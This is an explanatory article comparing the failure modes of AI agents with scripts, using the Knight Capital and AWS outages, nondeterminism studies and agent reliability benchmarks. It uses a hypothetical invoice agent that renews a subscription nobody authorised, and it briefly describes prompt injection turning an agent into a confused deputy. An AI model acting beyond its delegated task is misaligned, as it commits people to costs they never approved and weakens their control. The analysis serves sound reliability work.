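# How AI agents fail differently from scripts and other conventional automation

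## How scripts, API calls and AI agents run, and how conventional automation fails

Automation in computing means that software carries out a task without a person performing each step. For most of the history of computing, a developer decided those steps in advance. For example, a payroll program calculates wages on a fixed date, a nightly job copies a database, and an online shop forwards each order to a warehouse. AI agents, which companies began to deploy widely in the mid-2020s, choose each next action during the task by using a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. Agents now do many jobs that scripts did before, often with the same credentials and databases, but they fail in different ways, and some of the testing and supervision practices developed for scripts do not apply to agents.

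Conventional automation, such as scripts, scheduled jobs and API integrations, is software whose steps and conditions a developer wrote in advance. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it judges the task done.

### Scripts and API calls

A script is a file of instructions that a computer carries out in order. For example, a script that pays supplier invoices might open a folder, read the first invoice, look up the purchase order in a database and compare the two amounts. If they match and the supplier is on an approved list, the script submits a payment. Otherwise, it moves the invoice to another folder for a clerk. It repeats these steps until the first folder is empty. The developer wrote every branch before the first invoice arrived. If an invoice has a layout that the developer did not foresee, either an existing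 branch handles it, rightly or wrongly, or the computer reaches an instruction it cannot carry out and the script stops with an error message.

Such a script is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever the input and the state are the same. State is everything else that affects the program, including the contents of the database, the clock, files left by earlier runs and, when several programs run at once, the order in which they finish. A script can therefore pay an invoice on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday if someone changed the supplier list in between. If an engineer restores Monday's list, the script will pay the second invoice too.

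The script will usually submit the payment through an API call. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, and an API call is one such request, made in a fixed format for a defined operation. A payment API might require a payee, an amount, a currency and a credential that identifies the caller. The receiving program checks the credential, checks that each field is present and of the right type, applies any limits its developers set, performs the operation and returns a code for success or for a particular error. These checks do not verify the purpose of the payment, so a well-formed and authorised request to pay the wrong supplier will go through.

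### The agent loop

An agent makes the same API calls as a script but produces them differently. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern.

The harness is the ordinary software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which commands run. At the start of a task, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. According to InfoQ (2026), Codex puts this material into a single structured data object and sends it to the model through an API.

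The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. A model produces only text, so the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again either replies or requests a call. According to OpenAI, this repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. The message may be an answer or a follow-up question. The harness also appends the model's reasoning, which InfoQ says typically consists of steps in a plan, so an early plan becomes part of later prompts.

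The context is all the text that the model receives when it chooses an action: instructions, history, retrieved documents and tool results. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the ordered list of actions in that run. A reader could work out a payment script's trajectory beforehand from the script and the data, but not an agent's, because each of the agent's actions depends on a choice that the model has not yet made.

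The context grows with every pass through the loop. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of conversation, which could exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. The growing context also makes later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent happens to open one file before another, the contents of that file stay in the context and can affect its later choices, so a small difference at the third step can become a large one by the thirtieth.

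The model also decides when to stop. A script ends at its last instruction, whereas an agent ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool, or when it reaches a limit the harness sets on steps, time or cost. The rest of the system (the harness, the tools, the APIs and the databases behind them) is conventional software, so an agent can fail in all the conventional ways as well as in new ones.

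### One invoice workflow, three ways of doing it

OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and vendor record, notices unusual details and decides whether to proceed or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules quickly and consistently, and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use and adapts when information is missing.

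With an approved invoice, the three arrive at the same result. They part when a document-signing subscription, on which the processing of invoices depends, is about to lapse. The employee recognises a renewal as a new commitment and escalates it. Conventional software stops, because renewing subscriptions is not among its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task, since the work cannot continue without it, and attempt the payment.

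An agent could pass every technical check and still commit the company to a contract renewal that nobody asked it to make. The vendor may be on the approved list, the amount may be under the limit and the agent's credential may be valid. OpenAI therefore focuses on whether the renewal is part of the agent's task, rather than whether the agent can reach the payment API. Task scope is what the person who delegated the task authorised, which may be less than the agent's credentials permit. The gap between what is authorised and what is permitted seldom shows in a conventional payment program, because the program contains only the operations its developer put there. An agent can use any operation that its tools and credentials allow, in any combination, so the gap matters in practice.

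The example is an illustration by a company that sells agents. It doesn't show how often a real agent would attempt the renewal, and a cautious one might well ask first. It also makes conventional software look somewhat safer than it is, because software stops at the renewal only if its rules exclude renewals. A script with the rule "pay any invoice under $500 from an approved vendor" would pay a renewal invoice, and the next one a year later.

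The two payments still differ. The script would pay because an invoice arrived and met a condition that anyone with access to the file can read and change. It has no step that looks for lapsing subscriptions and finds a way to keep them active, whereas the agent would have supplied that step itself. But discussions of agents often wrongly assume that unforeseen input always makes a script halt safely.

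### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines failure, error and fault in terms that much of the dependable computing field still uses. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

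Suppose the developer of the payment script forgot that some suppliers bill in yen. The missing currency conversion is a fault, which can lie dormant for months while every invoice is in dollars. The first invoice in yen activates it, and the program then holds 80,000 dollars instead of 80,000 yen, which is an error. The service fails only if the payment goes out before a later check catches the error. The wrong amount then enters the supplier's accounting system as an external fault, which can cause further errors and failures there.

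Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is meant to do, so a program can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification left something out. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only when they see its results. The subscription renewal is disputable in this way because no component broke, and whether anything failed depends on what the company meant when it set the task.

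Failures also differ in how visible they are. A fail-stop system halts detectably on a fault instead of continuing with wrong results. A silent failure, as working engineers usually use the term, is a wrong result that raises no error. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. The mechanisms meant to detect failures can also go wrong, either by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm.

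A missing file, a rejected password or an empty field will usually stop a script with an error message that identifies the line that failed. But developers have to build in this fail-stop behaviour. The Unix shell, which runs many administrative scripts, by default continues to the next command after one fails. For example, a clean-up script might switch to a temporary folder and then delete everything in the current folder. If the temporary folder does not exist, the switch fails, and the script carries on and deletes everything in the folder where it started.

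Input that is correctly formatted but wrong causes similar trouble. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, followed an established procedure to remove a small number of servers from part of S3, its storage service. The engineer entered one input incorrectly. The command followed that input and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017).

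### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its own software. The most detailed public account is an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

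The software at fault was SMARS, an automated router that split each customer order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to trading venues. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a count of the shares already bought or sold to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, activating Power Peg would make it send child orders without stopping, but nothing activated it for seven years.

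In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would switch on the new function instead. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight. No one noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

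Knight received warnings on the day itself. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails, each naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for trading before the market opened had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. For each parent order, it sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool relied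 on people to watch it and fell behind when volumes were high.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old code, so the flag activated Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and other investors paid more or less than they otherwise would have. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought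 under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

Four faults had to coincide to cause the failure: the displaced counter, the leftover code, the recycled flag and the server that the technician missed. The failure was not fail-stop, because the router kept running at full speed and placing valid trades, and it had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The case fits poorly with the view that scripted software stops when it meets a situation outside its rules, since the router was following its rules throughout.

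### The AWS outage of October 2025

Knight's failure came from old code and a careless installation. The AWS outage on the night of 19 October 2025 began in automation that AWS engineers had built specifically for resilience, and no human mistake that night triggered it.

The disruption began in AWS's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated the process of updating their DNS records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a component called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently. Before an Enactor starts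 applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes plans far out of date. Just then, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one, and with it every address in the record. The empty record left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the record. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes reaches a certain point first.

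From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB in the region could not find it. Engineers identified the DNS record as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored it by hand by 2:25. The rest of the region took far longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through leases that need regular renewal, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Many leases lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to re-establish them all at once, the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and it took them until 4:14 to cut the incoming load and begin restarting machines selectively. Delays in network configuration followed, then faults in the load balancers that distribute traffic. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and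 a half hours after it began, although some database clusters remained out of service until the next morning.

For most customers the failure was obvious, because requests returned errors and websites went down. But fault detection also went wrong in both possible ways during the event, by raising false alarms and by missing a real fault. The load balancers' health checks failed on healthy machines because the network settings for some new servers had not yet arrived, and the system removed good capacity as a result. The missed fault was in the customer support system, which AWS had designed to bypass a certain source of account data if that source did not respond successfully. The source responded with invalid data, so the system didn't bypass it and locked legitimate customers out of their support cases.

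AWS's report gives no figure for the damage, and outside estimates are rough. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures against cloud outages, put the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The two estimates measure different losses, and the width of CyberCube's range mainly reflects how little anyone could know in the first days. The reach of the outage is clearer. According to CyberCube's analysis, reported in CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*, it affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in total. CBS News reported 11 million complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages.

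### What engineers could do afterwards

Both cases show that conventional automation can fail unsafely, but in each the investigators could afterwards say exactly what had gone wrong and where. Avižienis and colleagues divide fault removal into verification (finding that something is wrong), diagnosis (locating the cause) and correction. Engineers then repeat the verification to check that the correction hasn't caused problems elsewhere.

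Knight's failure can be traced to a counter in the wrong place, a function that should have been deleted years before, and one server that missed the update. Reproducing the fault would take only an order with the flag set and a server running the old code. Knight in effect reproduced it by accident, at great expense, when it removed the new code from the other seven servers and they began to behave like the eighth. Developers can fix the fault by deleting the function and adding a test that sends one order through the router and fails if any child order goes out after the order is complete. The SEC named several simple measures that could have prevented the loss, including a second look at the installation, proper use of the 97 e-mails, and a retest of Power Peg when its counter was moved in 2005.

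The AWS fault was harder to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can activate it at will and elusive if they cannot do so systematically, and they observe that most of the faults still left in large, complex software are elusive. Race conditions are a standard example. Engineers therefore cannot always reproduce a conventional software failure at will. Still, an elusive fault of this kind has a fixed mechanism. Once AWS's engineers had worked out the order of events, they knew that a test would have to hold back one Enactor until the other had begun its clean-up. Controlling the timing in this way produces the same outcome every time.

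AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before switching them back on. For EC2, it announced tests of the lease-recovery process to catch any later change that brings the problem back. The fixes and tests were still commitments at the time of the report, but each concerns an identifiable part of the system.

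A repair of this sort can also be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The company corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems had adequate controls against erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for responding only to that specific problem. A test that a fault stays fixed protects well against that fault but not against different ones. A well-run system accumulates many such tests over the years.

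Now suppose the invoice agent has renewed the subscription. Engineers can read any log the harness kept of the tool calls and the text the model received, but they will not find a line instructing the agent to renew subscriptions, because nobody wrote one. If they run the task again, the agent may leave the subscription alone. They can add an instruction forbidding renewals, but OpenAI describes instructions alone as a weak defence, and one correct run afterwards is little evidence that the next will be correct. A permission check outside the model can reliably block the payment. The need for such checks is one of several ways agents change how engineers test software and grant access.

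Government agencies give similar reasons why agents are hard to assess in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated and so turn minor errors into major ones. It also warns that outside material, such as a web page or an e-mail, can carry hostile instructions into the text that the model reads. These warnings stem from three properties of agents that conventional automation lacks or has in a much weaker form.

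An agent is probabilistic because the model usually selects its output by chance from more and less likely continuations, so the same task can end differently on different runs. It is context-dependent because each choice rests on all the text in the context, so details irrelevant to the task, such as wording, order or background material, can change the result. It is manipulable because the model receives instructions and data as one body of text, so an outsider who controls part of that text can redirect the agent. Security engineers call an agent redirected this way a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

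## Probabilistic behaviour: the same task can succeed once and fail the next time

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose an agent has an invoice to process, and the model gives a 70 per cent probability to opening the purchase order first and 30 per cent to reading the supplier's e-mails first. About three runs in ten will begin with the e-mails, even though the task, files and instructions are the same.

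Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. If the model gives a token the score z, the probability of picking that token at temperature T is proportional to exp(z/T). A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but even then an agent is usually less repeatable than a script.

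### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment that measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

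The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ can give 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each token depends on an enormous number of such additions.

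Horace He argues that when a model generates text, the order of the additions changes because of how the server batches requests, not because a graphics chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable moments, as many engineers assumed. The calculation gives exactly the same result every time if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. But a server handles requests from many users together, and the most efficient way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. When the server is busier, the additions happen in a different order and the last digits of the scores change. That seldom matters, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one comes first.

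The server as a whole is therefore as deterministic as a script, but its state includes other users' requests. AWS's engineers could control the timing of their race condition in a test, whereas a company that rents a model through an API can neither see nor control those requests.

He fixed the problem by rewriting the operations concerned so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix and 55 seconds with it, which some improvement reduced to 42. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, have since built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). An organisation that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts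 slower responses.

This helps engineers reproduce a failure, but the agent is repeatable only if everything it reads also stays the same. A tool result that contains the current time, for example, changes the input from one run to the next. Repeatable output can also be wrong. If the invoice agent renews the subscription that nobody asked it to renew, a deterministic version will renew it on every run with the same context.

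### How one early choice changes the rest of a run

The difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" is harmless, since both are true. But two runs of an agent may diverge at the first word of a tool call, and the result of that call then stays in the context.

An agent checking a $5,200 invoice against a $4,800 purchase order may reach different outcomes on different runs. In one run, it opens the purchase order first, sees that the amounts differ and passes the invoice to a clerk. In another, it reads the correspondence first and finds an email in which a buyer agreed to a $400 delivery charge. When it then opens the purchase order, it already has an explanation for the difference, so it pays the invoice. A manager might defend either outcome, but two suppliers with the same paperwork would be treated differently, and an auditor who compared the two logs would find little in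 common after the first step.

If a script completes a task once and fails the next time, an engineer can look for a change in the script's state. When an agent does the same, the only explanation may be that it was choosing between two options of similar probability.

### Two agents with the same average

Most published test results for agents are averages over many tasks, which do not show how the failures are distributed. For example, two agents that each attempt 100 tasks several times can both have an average success rate of 90 per cent. Agent A might always complete the same 90 tasks and fail the other 10, while Agent B fails each task 10 per cent of the time, independently of earlier runs.

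Outcome consistency measures how reliably an agent gets the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages this score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs always succeed or always fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task.

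| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| pass^5, averaged over tasks | 90% | 59% |
| Success rate with one retry after a failure | 90% | 99% |

B has a 90 per cent chance of success on each run, so its figures are (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With one retry, B fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A gains nothing from a retry, because it fails the same tasks again.

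Which agent is better depends on the job. A's weaknesses are easy to find, since one round of testing identifies the 10 tasks it fails, and a company can then send those to a person. Most scripts also fail this way. The payment script that cannot convert yen, for example, gets every yen invoice wrong. B has no fixed set of tasks that it fails, so any task it completed yesterday may fail today. But B's results are easy to improve by retrying, provided that someone notices each failure and the failed attempt has done no lasting harm. Retrying therefore works better for finding a document than for making a payment, because a second payment does not recover money that the first sent to the wrong supplier.

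Both measures need care when there are few runs. Evaluators estimate pass^k by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 15 ways to pick two successful runs and 28 ways to pick any two, so the estimate for pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent. Outcome consistency comes out too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score about 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly. With five runs, B would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

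Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. The score is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks, as B's are, so 0.64 is the minimum for an agent with an average accuracy of 90 per cent. The minimum is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University carried out the broadest test of this kind so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Drawing on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measured these four dimensions with 12 metrics.

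The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. The group used 165 GAIA questions at three levels of difficulty. Most people can answer GAIA questions with some effort, but an assistant has to search the web, read files or run code. In tau-bench, the agent works for an airline's customer service. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group kept the remaining 26.

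Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where it could, to exclude variation from sampling. Providers do not offer this setting for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so some of the variation in those models may still come from sampling.

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. The amount of computing each task used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget for even when the results are good.

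Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. A weak model can also be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time, which the group gives as the likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

#### Robustness

To measure robustness, the group changed the conditions and compared the success rate with that of undisturbed runs. It introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls, renamed or rearranged the data that tools returned, and had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with abbreviations and typos like a real user's.

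Most models handled the faults and the rearranged data almost perfectly, but the fault test was fairly mild. The group set the probability of a fault at 20 per cent per call. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then automatically retried the call up to three times, with an increasing chance of recovery. If the software worked that way, a fault reached the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so high scores are not surprising.

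Rewording the task caused more trouble than technical faults did. When the wording changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, however the customer asks for it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a different web search.

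#### Predictability

After each task, the group asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. An agent has good calibration if, for example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. It has good discrimination if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores do not help anyone decide which results to check.

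Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was particularly well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The appendix results are less encouraging than the general trend. On tau-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat. For most models on that benchmark, discarding the lowest-confidence results raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This filtering worked better on GAIA, notably for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

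#### Safety

Safety here means only how often agents break the rules of their task and how much harm this could cause. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation or skipping an identity check. The newest and most capable models had noticeably fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common problem on tau-bench, for all models, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The group left safety out of its overall score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

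#### What the results are worth

Overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Part of the slow growth comes from how the group built the score. Resistance to faults and resistance to rearranged data together make up two ninths of it, and both were already near their maximum. Outcome consistency had more room to improve, so its weak results are better evidence that reliability is lagging.

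Other limits affect the study's numbers. The group used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced a different profile. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the success rate. The simulated customer in tau-bench varies its wording between runs, and web pages in GAIA can change, so not all the variation comes from the agent. Conversely, temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, where developers often choose a higher setting to get better results. The study also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so its scores may not apply to them.

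Better models could remove the problem, since an agent that succeeds at everything is also perfectly consistent, and the minimum for outcome consistency rises with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep producing harder ones. Their reply is weaker for routine work, because an agent may well reach 99 per cent accuracy on a simple, fixed job. Even then, if its failures are spread like B's, the chance of 100 correct runs in a row is only 37 per cent.

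### Many steps in one task

The same calculation applies to a single task with many steps. If a task needs all 100 of its steps to succeed and each has a 99 per cent chance, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. Small changes in the success rate per step therefore make a large difference to long tasks.

This kind of multiplication is a poor model of an agent, although engineers have long used it for machines whose parts fail independently. An agent reads the result of each action and can often repair a mistake. If it repairs half of its mistakes, a 99 per cent success rate per step is effectively 99.5 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. But an error can also carry into later steps and cause more errors. When a task suits the model badly, many of its steps tend to be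 harder, so failures cluster in some tasks and are absent from others.

The same caution applies to several agents working together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same cases. Suppose one agent gets 10 per cent of its invoices wrong, and a second agent that checks them misses 10 per cent of errors. If the two agents' errors were independent, only 1 per cent of invoices would go out wrong. But if both agents use the same model, the checker may miss the very errors that the first agent is prone to make, and the figure could be as high as 10 per cent.

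### Time horizons and the half-life model

The most widely cited measurements of how agents handle longer tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its tasks are mostly in software, and it measures their length by the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it is likely to succeed 80 per cent of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

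The horizons have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

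A 50 per cent horizon is of limited use to a company that needs work done correctly nearly every time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, METR's original figures were 59 minutes at 50 per cent and only 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule connecting them. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The 50 per cent horizon H is then the agent's half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

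On this model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Ord thought a constant failure rate could arise if a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole, which would mean that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called the data suggestive and noted that the model might not hold for other types of task.

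Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. A falling rate fit best for every AI model, which means that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99 per cent horizon only one twentieth as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

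### What repeated runs add

A further difficulty is that METR's curve compares different tasks and does not follow one task from beginning to end. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It completes 47 per cent of the one-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. At two hours it still completes 44 per cent, whereas a single half-life that matched the one-hour result would give 22 per cent. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

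Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises within a task, however good the data are. Zhao therefore looked at whether repeated runs of the same task agree. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The rate rises during a task if two successes are more common than that, and falls if they are less common.

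When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of METR's two datasets, the results suggested a rising rate for the five most capable models. In the newer dataset, they suggested a rising rate for most of the leading models, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The work is a single-author preprint that relies on assumptions the data cannot confirm, and Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and writing. Even a rising rate would not prove that errors build up, since long tasks may be harder for agents than the human times suggest.

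The repeated runs also give some idea of whether real agents resemble A or B. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83 per cent of cases all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50 per cent horizon becomes about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if four runs must all succeed. It would become four times shorter under Ord's original half-life model with independent runs.

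On METR's tasks, agents are closer to A than their average success rate would suggest. This is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. METR's tasks range from very short ones to ones that take a person many hours, so many are either easy or hopeless for a given model and produce the same outcome every time. On tasks at the edge of its ability, an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For a company that relies on retries, a second attempt will often rescue fewer tasks than B's rise from 90 to 99 per cent suggests.

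## Context-dependent behaviour: what surrounds the task changes the result

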